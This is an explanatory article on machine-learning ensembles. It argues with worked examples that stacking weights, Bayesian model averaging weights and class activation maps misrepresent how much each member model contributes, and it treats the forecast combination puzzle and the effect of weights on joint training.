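# Why learned ensemble weights and class activation maps do not show how much each member contributes

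## What is an ensemble, and what could it mean for a member to contribute?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a system that combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one output. The members may all be of one kind, like the decision trees in a random forest, or they may differ in design and come from different organisations. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from over 90 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the result as its official short-term forecast. Combining helps mainly because members make different mistakes. When one forecast is too high and another too low, their average tends to be closer to the truth.

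An ensemble is harder to explain than its parts. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves this for several kinds of explanation. One involves checking whether a given set of input features is enough to fix the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A computer can check this quickly for a single decision tree or a single linear model. For an ensemble of such models, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With linear models, this is true even for ensembles of two.

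People therefore use something simpler, the combination weight, which is the number that multiplies a member's output before the outputs are added. *Super Learner* (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026), a tutorial for epidemiologists, calls such weights "interpretable as relative contributions". In *Automated Multi-label Classification of Eleven Retinal Diseases*, Cao-Xue, Comlekoglu and colleagues (2025) used a further model to combine six neural networks. They took that model's importance scores as the relative contribution of each network, and inferred that different networks had specialized in different diseases. Whether these interpretations are correct depends on how the ensemble uses its members' outputs and on what "contribution" means.

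### Three ways to combine members

Suppose that $M$ members sort an input into one of several classes. Member $j$ computes a raw score, or logit, $f_{j,k}$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_{j,k} = \frac{e^{f_{j,k}}}{\sum_l e^{f_{j,l}}}$$

Member $j$ has the combination weight $w_j$. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to one.

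In voting, each member backs its most probable class, $\hat{y}_j$, and the class with the largest weighted total wins:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = k]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. With equal weights this is majority voting. A single extreme score cannot dominate the result, but a vote at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) gives this loss of confidence information as the method's main drawback.

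Probability averaging keeps the confidence:

$$\bar{p}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, p_{j,k}$$

Score averaging combines the raw scores and applies the softmax afterwards, which amounts to multiplying the members' probabilities:

$$\bar{q}_k = \frac{e^{\sum_j w_j f_{j,k}}}{\sum_l e^{\sum_j w_j f_{j,l}}} \;\propto\; \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_{j,k}^{\,w_j}$$

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, liken probability averaging to a logical "or" and score averaging to a logical "and". Under score averaging, one member that gives a class a probability near zero can nearly rule it out. They also prove that, under either rule with equal weights, the ensemble's log probability for the correct answer is never below the average of its members' log probabilities.

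*Automated Bi-Fold Weighted Ensemble Algorithms and its Application to Brain Tumor Detection* (Huang, Rizwan and Ali, 2024) gives an example in which three models assign class zero probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, class zero wins the vote two to one, its average probability is 0.533, and score averaging gives it 0.503. If the third model's probability falls to 0.05, the vote stays the same and the average probability is still above one half, at 0.517, but score averaging gives 0.441 and the decision flips. So even with the weights unchanged, whether the third model overturns the decision depends on the combination rule. Changing the weights can also flip the decision. The paper shows that weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 lower class zero's average probability in the original example to 0.36.

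The choice of rule also affects accuracy in practice. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares ensembles of two to eight models, each using a single modality, on the CREMA-D dataset. Score averaging was the most accurate at every size, and plain probability averaging was the least accurate. Calibrating the models first, so that their confidence matched how often they were right, closed part of the gap.

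### Where the weights come from

Sometimes the designer fixes the weights in advance. If the designer makes them equal, they carry no information about the members, because they aren't based on any measurement. Huang and colleagues instead used each member's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses. They divided each score by the sum of all the scores, so each weight is a rescaled measure of how well that member performs alone.

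A second method, stacking, fits the members first and then learns the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible on data the members were not fitted to. In a simulated study of a disease, Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez used Super Learner, a stacking procedure, to combine a lasso (a regression that shrinks weak predictors towards zero), a random forest and a constant that always predicts the average rate of disease. The weights were 0.685, 0.315 and zero, respectively.

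Designers of neural networks can also train the members jointly, often together with the ensemble weights, to improve the ensemble's final output. With equal weights, joint training minimises the loss of the average, $\mathcal{L}(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{f}_j, \mathbf{y})$, where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is member $j$'s output and $\mathbf{y}$ the correct answer. Independent training minimises the average of the losses, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{f}_j, \mathbf{y})$. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that independent training worked better, even though joint training directly optimises the ensemble's output. Five copies of the image network ResNet-18 reached 68.1% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after independent training and 62.7% after joint training.

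They traced the failure to diversity, which they define as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. Jointly trained members can easily raise diversity by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. This gain does not carry over to new data. Because of these shifts, a jointly trained member's output may not be a sensible answer on its own, so its solo performance is a poor guide to its role in the ensemble.

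### Four meanings of "contribution"

The lasso and the forest from the tutorial can serve to separate four things that people mean by the word.

Stand-alone accuracy is how well a member does by itself. On 100 test cases the lasso had an AUC of 0.849 and the forest one of 0.825. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it.)

A member's share of the output is the fraction of the ensemble's combined number on one input that comes from that member. For the first person in the test set, the lasso predicted a 0.253 probability of disease and the forest predicted 0.057. The ensemble's prediction was therefore 0.685 × 0.253 + 0.315 × 0.057, or 0.191. The forest supplied about 9% of that number, although it holds 31% of the weight. For the probability of *no* disease, the forest's share is 37%. The forest's share therefore differs from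 its weight and, even for one person, depends on which class is chosen.

Decisiveness is whether removing the member would change the ensemble's decision on one input. If the ensemble reports disease when the probability is above one half, neither member is decisive for this person, because both give probabilities far below one half.

A member's added value is the change in the ensemble's accuracy over a dataset when that member is included. The ensemble's AUC was 0.841, slightly below the lasso's alone, so adding the forest made the result slightly worse. In a separate cross-validation on the training data, the ensemble did slightly better than the lasso on squared error, which the weights were fitted to minimise (0.1584 against 0.1593). Both differences are too small to rely on, but even the sign of a member's added value can depend on how accuracy is measured.

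The last two meanings are related. When accuracy is the proportion of correct decisions, a member's added value is the proportion of inputs on which including it corrects the ensemble's decision, minus the proportion on which including it makes the decision wrong. A member can therefore be decisive often and still add nothing if these proportions are equal.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Members X, Y and Z sort ten images into two classes by averaging their probabilities with equal weights. On eight images, they assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 to the correct class. On the other two, they assign it 0.45, 0.40 and 0.90. The averages are 0.75 and 0.58, so the ensemble classifies all ten images correctly.

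| Member | Weight | Stand-alone accuracy | Average share of the output | Images on which it is decisive | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | 80% | 38.9% | 0 of 10 | 0 points |
| Y | 1/3 | 80% | 36.6% | 0 of 10 | 0 points |
| Z | 1/3 | 20% | 24.5% | 2 of 10 | 20 points |

Z is by far the worst member by itself and supplies the smallest share, yet it is the only one whose removal lowers accuracy. X and Y score zero because removing either one leaves the other to compensate, but removing both lowers accuracy to 20%. The weights are identical throughout and match none of these rankings.

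Such reversals occur in real ensembles. Kim and colleagues studied nine forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending December 25, 2021. The least accurate forecast added the most value because it was the only one that overestimated deaths, while the others all underestimated them. That week was unusual. Across ten models and two years of forecasts for the 50 states, the more accurate models mostly added more value. Stand-alone accuracy therefore gives a fair first guess at added value but doesn't replace measuring it. *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (2026) reports a real but similarly imperfect correlation between accuracy and learned weights.

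### Atto's objection to weights and maps

For ensembles that classify images, researchers often show class activation maps (CAMs) as well as weights. A CAM is a heatmap of the image regions whose features raised a network's score for a class. Papers use these maps differently. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) averages the maps of nine members and presents the result as the regions that mattered most to the ensemble's prediction. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) shows maps from only one member and warns that they do not explain the ensemble.

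Atto (2025), in *Softlog-Softmax Layers and Divergences Contribute to a Computationally Dependable Ensemble Learning*, objected that showing a selection of maps or the learned weights "conceals a great deal of relevant information". Atto considers an ensemble that has come to copy its best member. Its weights are one-hot, meaning one for that member and zero for the rest (Atto calls this a Dirac function). These weights don't show whether the other members learned anything. In the Super Learner example, the constant, which predicts only the average rate of disease, received a weight of zero, but a near-duplicate of the lasso might have received zero too. Atto holds that maps have the same defect.

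Atto distinguishes two situations that can both produce uniform weights, where every member has the same weight. The members may be equivalent on every input, or each may be the best on its own portion of the data, with the portions balancing out.

This follows from logic alone. An ensemble of this kind has one weight per member for the whole dataset, but describing the members' behaviour takes a table with one entry per member per input, and many different tables lead to the same weights. Atto does not show how often training ends at either extreme, but weights between the extremes are ambiguous too. For example, a weight of 0.315 could belong to a forest that is a little worse than the lasso for every patient, or to one that is much better for a minority of patients.

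How much the objection matters depends on what "contribution" means. One-hot weights settle the question for three of the four meanings, because a member with zero weight has no share of the output, is never decisive and adds no value to the ensemble as it stands. They don't show how good that member is by itself, or whether it could therefore take over if the member with all the weight failed.

A numerical example with two members, A and B, illustrates both parts of the argument. The members choose between two classes, and the data fall into two equal halves. Each member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 where it is strong and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, where it is weak.

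| Pattern | A, first half | A, second half | B, first half | B, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominates, B learned nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A dominates, B learned half the task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and B are equivalent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and B take turns | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose the ensemble averages probabilities, and its designer wants to maximize the average probability of the correct answer. If A dominates, the best weights are one for A and zero for B, whatever B has learned. If the two members are equivalent or take turns, equal weights do as well as any others.

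## What does a learned weight measure?

A stacking weight is the solution to an optimisation problem, so its meaning depends on the quantity that the designer optimises. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, give the usual objective for members that output probabilities. Let $p_{j,i}$ be the probability that member $j$ assigned to the outcome that actually occurred in case $i$, after training on all the other cases. With $M$ members and $n$ cases, the weights are

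$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, p_{j,i}\Big)$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The objective takes the logarithm of the combined probability, so it scores the mixture rather than each member. If it took the logarithm of each member's probability separately, as in $\sum_j w_j \sum_i \log p_{j,i}$, the highest score would always come from putting all the weight on the best single member. Instead, a member gets weight by assigning high probability to outcomes that the rest of the ensemble gives low probability.

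In an invented example, members C and D sort ten images into two classes. On eight images, C gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and D gives it 0.4. On the other two, C gives it 0.001 and D gives it 0.9. The objective is highest when C has a weight of 0.64 and D has 0.36.

The number 0.64 has an exact meaning. At the best weights, moving a little weight from one member to another brings no gain. For every member with a positive weight, this requires

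$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{j,i}}{\sum_l w_l\, p_{l,i}} = 1$$

Multiplying both sides by $w_j$ gives

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_j\, p_{j,i}}{\sum_l w_l\, p_{l,i}}$$

The fraction on the right is member $j$'s share of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class in case $i$. The weight is therefore the average of this share over the cases. C supplies 80% of that probability on each of the eight images and 0.2% on each of the other two, which averages to 64%.

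Of the four meanings of "contribution", a stacking weight measures only the share of the output, averaged over the data used to fit the weights. This average does not show that C supplies almost nothing on two images. The equality between weight and average share also depends on using logarithmic loss and averaging probabilities. It does not hold for the lasso and the forest in the Super Learner example, because those weights minimised squared error.

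### When a weight shows how often a member is best

The best member for a case is the one that gave the actual outcome the highest probability. Yao and colleagues prove that if the best member usually leads by a wide margin, a member's stacking weight is also approximately the probability that it is the best member for a given case.

Two numbers, $L$ and $\epsilon$, make "wide" and "usually" precise. A margin of $L$ on the logarithmic scale means that the winner's probability is at least $e^L$ times that of any other member, which is a factor of about 20 when $L = 3$. The winner may fall short of that margin in at most a proportion $\epsilon$ of cases. Members are well separated when $L$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small.

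When member $j$ wins by a wide margin, the other members add almost nothing to the combined probability, so the proof approximates the logarithm of that probability as $\log w_j + \log p_{j,i}$. Under this approximation, the weights affect the objective only through $\sum_j \pi_j \log w_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the proportion of cases that member $j$ wins. This sum is largest when each $w_j$ equals $\pi_j$.

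The error bound limits the fall in the ensemble's expected log score to the order of $\epsilon + e^{-L}$ if a designer replaces the stacking weights with the winning proportions. The two sets of weights could still differ noticeably if the score hardly changes between them. The constant in the bound grows as a member's weight or winning proportion approaches zero, so the guarantee is weakest for members that rarely win. A separate theorem covers weights of exactly zero. Winning depends on the outcome as well as the input, so a poor member can win some cases by luck.

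In an example from the paper, 75% of outcomes are negative. One model gives negative outcomes a probability of 0.99 and the other gives them 0.01. The first model therefore assigns the higher probability to the actual outcome in 75% of cases, and its stacking weight is 0.755. The weight is close to that share because the better model's probability in each case is 99 times the other's.

The gap between weight and share of wins grows when the models are less extreme. If they give negative outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the margin falls to a factor of four. The first model still wins 75% of cases, but its weight rises to 0.917. In both versions, the best mixture gives negative outcomes a probability of 0.75, and reaching that from 0.8 and 0.2 requires a larger weight on the first model. The error goes the other way for members C and D, where C wins 80% of the images but has a weight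 of only 0.64. Reading weights as winning proportions therefore requires checking the margins first, and anyone who has the margins can just as easily count the wins directly.

### The member with the largest weight may not be the best one

C has the larger weight, but D has the better log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. C scores −1.47 and D scores −0.75, because C's two failures are severe. In the ensemble, D's predictions compensate for those failures, and the score improves to −0.49. A designer who could deploy only one member and wanted the best log score should choose D. C would be the better choice by number of correct decisions, since it gets eight images right and D gets two.

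Yao (2019) points out in *Bayesian Aggregation* that the member with the largest stacking weight may beat the others most of the time and still score arbitrarily low on the remaining cases. Yao also advises against discarding members with small weights, because a member that is weak overall can be the best on part of the data.

A weight in Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is instead the probability that a model is the true one, given the data and the assumption that one of the candidates is true. If the candidates start out equally probable, the model with the largest weight is also the best single model by BMA's criterion, which is the probability of the observed data under each model.

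BMA weights depend on how much better or worse each model predicts every observation. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds in favour of the first model typically double with each observation. After ten observations they are about 1,000 to 1, while the stacking weight that suits this process stays at 0.917. Yao notes that when none of the candidates is true, BMA almost always puts all its weight on the closest one as the data grow, even if another is nearly as close.

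A BMA weight can also change for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian modeller specifies a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. In one of Yao's examples, the prior is so wide that it is practically flat over the range of the data. Making it ten times wider would hardly affect the fitted model's predictions but would divide the model's odds by about ten.

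*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) compares BMA and stacking on statistical models generated from a written prompt. BMA put most of its weight on a single model, while stacking spread its weight over several, but their predictions were equally accurate. A reader who took the weights as contributions would draw opposite conclusions about the same candidate models.

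### Identical members can split their weight in any way

Suppose that members 1 and 2 give the same probability $p_i$ in every case, and let $r_i$ be the weighted total from all the other members. The ensemble's probability is then

$$w_1 p_i + w_2 p_i + r_i = (w_1 + w_2)\,p_i + r_i$$

Only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ affects the output. If the best sum is 0.6, the ensemble makes the same predictions whether the weights are 0.3 and 0.3, 0.6 and 0, or any other split. If the ensemble contains only these two members, every pair of weights from uniform to one-hot is equally good. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, because no amount of data can determine them.

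Something other than the data must therefore choose the split. Often it is a regulariser, a term that the designer adds to the objective to prevent overfitting. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the two weights are equal. A Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of weights, adds the term

$$(\lambda - 1)(\log w_1 + \log w_2)$$

When $\lambda$ is above one, this term also favours an equal split, and Yao and colleagues note that it makes the objective strictly concave, so only one solution remains. When $\lambda$ is below one, the term's sign reverses and it favours setting one of the two weights to zero. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights has no effect, because that sum is always one.

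Without a regulariser, the choice of weights depends on the solver, the algorithm that searches for the best ones. Many solvers start from some initial weights and move in whichever direction improves the objective. If the ensemble consists of two identical members, no direction improves the objective, so the weights stay where they started. Initial weights of 0.5 and 0.5 stay uniform, and initial weights of 0.99 and 0.01 stay nearly one-hot, even though the members agree completely in both cases.

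Ensembles often contain similar members, though rarely exact copies. *OBBStacking* (2022) combines systems that detect objects in aerial and satellite images. In an ensemble of three detectors, one called Swin 12 had a weight of 0.24. When three more detectors from the Swin family joined, its weight fell to 0.09, although Swin 12 had not changed. The four Swin detectors had weights between 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to 0.36. The other two detectors had weights of 0.45 and 0.24. (These weights do not have to sum to one.) Each Swin detector therefore ranks far below the other two, but the family as a whole has the second-largest weight. For groups of similar members, the total is a better guide than the individual weights.

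Yao describes stacking as immune to duplicate models, which is true of its predictions but not of its weights. In BMA, however, a duplicate can change the prediction too. If every model starts with the same prior probability, adding a copy of one doubles the starting odds in its favour relative to the other models.

A common check is to fit the weights several times on different parts of the data. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez did this five times with their lasso and forest. The lasso's weight ranged from 0.694 to 0.819 and the forest's from 0.181 to 0.306. They judged this variation relatively small, but the forest's largest weight was about 1.7 times its smallest. The check can detect weights that depend on a few cases, but not identical members, because a solver that starts from equal weights will split the weight equally between them every time.

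### Very different weights can be almost equally accurate

When members are similar but not identical, a single best set of weights usually exists, but the ensemble's accuracy may barely depend on it. Take two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity, with mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.2, whose errors have a covariance of 0.9. The best weight for the first forecast is

$$w^* = \frac{1.2 - 0.9}{1.0 + 1.2 - 2 \times 0.9} = 0.75$$

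With this weight, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of 0.975. The error is 1.000 both with equal weights and with all the weight on the first forecast, so every weighting between those two comes within 3% of the best possible error.

The general formula explains why. For any weight $w$ on the first forecast,

$$\text{error}(w) = \text{error}(w^*) + (w - w^*)^2\, D$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, here 0.4. The cost of a wrong weight depends on the square of the mistake, so small mistakes cost very little. It also depends on how much the members disagree. With identical members $D$ is zero and the weight makes no difference. Weights are best determined when members disagree strongly, which fits with the condition in Yao and colleagues' theorem that members must be well separated.

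Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends this analysis to any number of members and to a family of accuracy measures that includes squared error and the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities. (The log score is not in the family.) The best fixed weights minimise

$$\sum_j w_j S_j - \sum_{j<l} w_j w_l\, d_{jl}$$

where $S_j$ is member $j$'s expected loss and $d_{jl}$ is the expected disagreement between members $j$ and $l$. The second sum is the ensemble's diversity. A member can therefore have a large weight because it is accurate or because it disagrees with the others, and the weight alone does not show which. If all members are equally accurate, the best weights depend only on their disagreements.

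Economists have known for decades that optimised weights often bring no benefit. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) traces the theory of optimal weights to Bates and Granger (1969). It traces the name "forecast combination puzzle" to Stock and Watson (2004), who described the repeated finding that simple combinations, usually averages with equal weights, beat sophisticated ones in practice.

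Estimation error is part of the explanation. The best weights are unknown, so the forecaster has to estimate them from limited data. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that this makes the combined forecast more variable, and can make it biased even if every member is unbiased. Equal weights avoid these problems because they require no estimation. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) points out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would be little better than equal weights.

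Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the standard statistical tests have difficulty detecting a benefit even when there is one. They consider the usual kind of ensemble, in which the forecaster fits the members first and then the weights. They prove that the standard test almost never distinguishes two sets of weights if the gap between them shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$ as the number of observations $T$ grows. This threshold falls slowly, again because the loss of accuracy depends on the square of the gap. Sixteen times as much data only halves the threshold, but cuts the ordinary error in estimating a weight to a quarter.

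In their simulations with a true best weight of 0.25, the standard test detected the difference between equal and optimised weights less than half the time when there were fewer than 1,000 observations. They also devised a test that takes the two steps into account. In one simulation with 5,000 observations and a smaller departure from equal weights, the new test detected the difference 65% of the time and the standard test 1%. So when a study finds no difference in accuracy between two sets of weights, the test may have been too weak to detect one.

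Frazier and colleagues also combined two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. Equal weights had an average log score of 3.3481, slightly better than the 3.3459 of the optimised weights. On data from 2005 to 2019, the standard test found no significant advantage for the optimised weights (p = 0.83). Fitting the members and the weights together raised the score to 3.3596, a statistically significant improvement. This gain came from changing the members as well as the weights, and it may not carry over to large neural networks, where Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training reduced accuracy.

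Recent attempts to solve the puzzle often try to improve something other than the weights. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, treat the simple average as a factor shared by all the forecasts and search for further factors that add information. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* uses the combination's own past errors to adjust its next forecast. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, train a neural network on simulated data to produce the combined forecast without first fitting members and then estimating weights. On real data, the network is competitive with equal weights and sometimes better.

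The puzzle means that unequal weights are weak evidence of unequal contributions. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) compares stacking on classification tasks with and without the common rule that weights cannot be negative. Stacking did not need the rule to improve accuracy, but the paper recommends it because negative weights make each member's contribution harder to interpret. The percentages that people read as contributions are therefore partly the result of a rule chosen for readability.

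### A weight multiplies an output whose size varies

A member contributes its weight multiplied by its output, and the output changes from one input to the next. Even a precisely determined weight therefore does not show how much the member contributes. The output has the greatest effect in score averaging, because raw scores have no upper limit.

Consider two members that choose between two classes, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each member's margin is its score for class one minus its score for class two, so a positive margin favours class one. On a particular input, the first member has a margin of +0.5 and the second has a margin of −4. The combined margin is

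$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$$

The ensemble chooses class two because the second member's weighted margin is twice the first member's, even though the second member has only a fifth of the weight. With these weights, the second member determines the ensemble's choice in any disagreement where its margin is more than four times the first member's.

The result depends on the combination rule. Converted into probabilities for class one, the two margins are 0.622 and 0.018.

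| Rule | Combined result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score averaging | margin of −0.4, or a probability of 0.401 for class one | class two |
| Probability averaging | probability of 0.502 for class one | class one |
| Weighted voting | 0.8 for class one, 0.2 for class two | class one |

Probability averaging limits the second member's influence because no probability can fall below zero. With these weights, the second member cannot overrule the first when the first gives its preferred class a probability above 0.625. In weighted voting, each member's vote has a fixed size, so the second member, with 20% of the weight, can never change the result.

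Percentages can also mislead when members' contributions have opposite signs. In score averaging, the two members add +0.4 and −0.8 to a total of −0.4, so their shares of the output are −100% and 200%. Reporting the weighted margins themselves is clearer.

Weights in score averaging also depend on the scale of each member's scores. Suppose two members have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second member's scores are doubled on every input. Halving its weight to 0.1 keeps every weighted margin the same. Rescaling the weights to sum to one then gives about 0.89 and 0.11, which makes every combined margin about 11% larger but changes no decision. A small weight may therefore mean only that a member's scores are large, for example because the member is overconfident.

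Regression coefficients have the same problem, because the coefficient for a distance depends on whether the distance is in metres or kilometres. The usual remedy, which also works here, is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of that member's margins. The product shows how much the member typically moves the combined score. If the margins in the example had standard deviations of 0.5 and 4, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give products of 0.4 and 0.8, so the member with the smaller weight would typically move the score twice as much.

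## What stays hidden when one member takes all the weight?

When member 1 has all the weight, the ensemble's output is member 1's output. Swapping member 2 for a random number generator would leave every prediction unchanged, so the ensemble's outputs contain no information about member 2.

If member 2's zero weight comes from stacking, it does carry some information. Let $p_{0,i}$ be the probability that the rest of the ensemble gives to the actual outcome in case $i$. Moving a small weight $v$ to member 2 changes the average log score to

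$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-v)\,p_{0,i} + v\,p_{2,i}\big)$$

The slope of this expression at $v = 0$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{2,i}}{p_{0,i}} - 1$$

The log score is concave in $v$, so if raising $v$ slightly from zero brings no gain, raising it further won't either. Member 2 therefore gets zero weight when the average of the ratio $p_{2,i}/p_{0,i}$ is one or less, a condition that very different members can meet.

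Suppose that member 1 gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on 65% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 35%. Here are three candidates for member 2:

| Member 2 | Probability on the 65% | Probability on the 35% | Average ratio | Weight | Average probability by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of member 1 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.986 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Failure that learned nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0 | 0.50 |
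| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.64 |

All three ensembles make identical predictions. But if member 1 broke down, the near-copy could replace it with almost no loss, the specialist could replace it on about a third of the inputs, and the failed member would be useless. Even the average ratio barely distinguishes the near-copy from the specialist, but the individual ratios differ clearly. They stay between 0.98 and 0.99 for the near-copy and are either 0.56 or 1.8 for the specialist. Anyone who has fitted stacking weights already has the numbers needed to check these ratios.

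### A member can be the best on 35% of inputs and get no weight

The specialist's zero depends on how common its inputs are. Let $q$ be the proportion of inputs on which member 2 gives 0.9 and member 1 gives 0.5, with the probabilities reversed on the rest. If member 2 has weight $v$, the average log score is

$$(1-q)\log(0.9 - 0.4v) + q\log(0.5 + 0.4v)$$

Its slope at $v = 0$ is

$$0.4\left(\frac{q}{0.5} - \frac{1-q}{0.9}\right)$$

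The slope is zero or negative when $0.9q \le 0.5(1-q)$, which means $q \le 5/14$, or about 0.357. Above that threshold, the best weight is $v = 3.5q - 1.25$, until it reaches one at $q = 9/14$, or about 0.643. A member that is best on 35% of inputs therefore gets a weight of zero, one that is best on 40% gets 0.15, and one that is best on 65% gets all the weight.

The threshold depends on the objective and the combination rule. If the designer maximises the average probability of the correct class instead of its logarithm, member 2 gets zero weight whenever $q$ is below one half. If the designer keeps the logarithm but averages raw scores, the slope at $v = 0$ is proportional to $0.5q - 0.1(1-q)$ and the threshold falls to one sixth, so the same specialist, best on 35% of inputs, would get a positive weight.

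A member can also get zero weight by chance. If a member is the best on 40% of all inputs, it will be the best on 35 or fewer in a random sample of 100 about 18% of the time. Stacking with probability averaging then gives it zero weight, although its optimal weight over the whole population is 0.15.

A weight of zero is also best only for the mix of inputs in the fitting data. If the specialist's inputs rose from 35% to 60% of the total after deployment, its best weight would rise from zero to 0.85. Yao and colleagues warn that ordinary stacking optimises average performance over the data used to fit the weights, so a designer has to adjust the weights when the population differs.

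### How much a zero weight rules out

Yao and colleagues prove a limit on what zero weights can hide. Suppose again that the winner leads by a factor of at least $e^L$ in all but a proportion $\epsilon$ of cases. If a member has zero stacking weight, the proportion of cases it wins is at most

$$e^{-L} + \epsilon$$

In the two-member example, the winner's probability is always 1.8 times the loser's, so $e^L = 1.8$ and $\epsilon = 0$. The theorem then allows a member with zero weight to win up to $1/1.8$, or about 56%, of the cases, though the true threshold is 36%.

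The gap comes from the cases that the member loses. If its ratio is $e^L$ where it wins and $r$ where it loses, the condition for zero weight is

$$q\,e^L + (1-q)\,r \le 1$$

The proof sets $r$ to zero because the theorem has to cover members that fail completely on the cases they lose. In the example, $r$ is 0.56, which helps member 2 and lowers the threshold.

Some members come close to the theorem's limit. Suppose member 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 55% of inputs, where member 1 gives it 0.5. On the remaining 45%, member 2 gives it 0.001 and member 1 gives it 0.9. The average ratio of member 2's probability to member 1's is 0.55 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.0011, or 0.991, so member 2 gets no weight even though it is better on most inputs.

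The limit is more useful when the margins are wide. If the winner's probability is always at least 20 times the loser's, a member with zero weight can win at most 5% of cases. If the factor is below two, the theorem doesn't rule out that the member wins most cases.

In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao makes the stronger claim that a model which beats all the others on some subset of the data keeps a non-zero weight "no matter how poorly it fits everywhere else". The examples above contradict this, as does another version of the example from Yao and colleagues in which 75% of outcomes are negative. If the first model gives a negative outcome a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4, the second predicts the other 25% of cases better. It still gets zero weight, because mixing it in would move the ensemble's probability further below the ideal 0.75.

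A member that is best on a proportion $q$ of cases always keeps some weight if the probability it assigns on those cases is more than $1/q$ times the rest of the ensemble's. To meet this condition, a member that is best on only 1% of cases would need to assign more than 100 times the rest of the ensemble's probability on them.

### In joint training, a low weight can make a member worse

Stacking fits the weights after the members are trained, so a member with zero weight keeps what it has learned, including any specialty. In joint training, a member's weight also affects how fast it learns.

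Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. Under score averaging with the usual log loss, the gradient for member $j$'s score for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_{j,k}} = w_j\,(\bar{q}_k - y_k)$$

where $\bar{q}_k$ is the ensemble's probability for the class, and $y_k$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. The term in brackets is the ensemble's error, which is the same for every member. Only the weight differs. Jeffares and colleagues derive the version with equal weights, in which $w_j = 1/M$.

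Suppose two members have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The ensemble's error on that class is 0.1, so the members receive training signals of 0.099 and 0.001. If the second member by itself gives the correct class a probability of only 0.5, training it alone would produce a signal of 0.5, 500 times as large. A member with a weight of zero receives no signal.

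Probability averaging has a similar effect. The size of the signal for the correct class is

$$\frac{w_j\,p_{j,k}}{\sum_l w_l\,p_{l,k}} \times (1 - p_{j,k})$$

The training signal a member receives is the product of two factors. The first is its share of the ensemble's probability for the correct class, and the second is the signal it would receive if it trained alone. A member with a small share therefore learns slowly, whether because its weight is small or because it gives the correct class a low probability.

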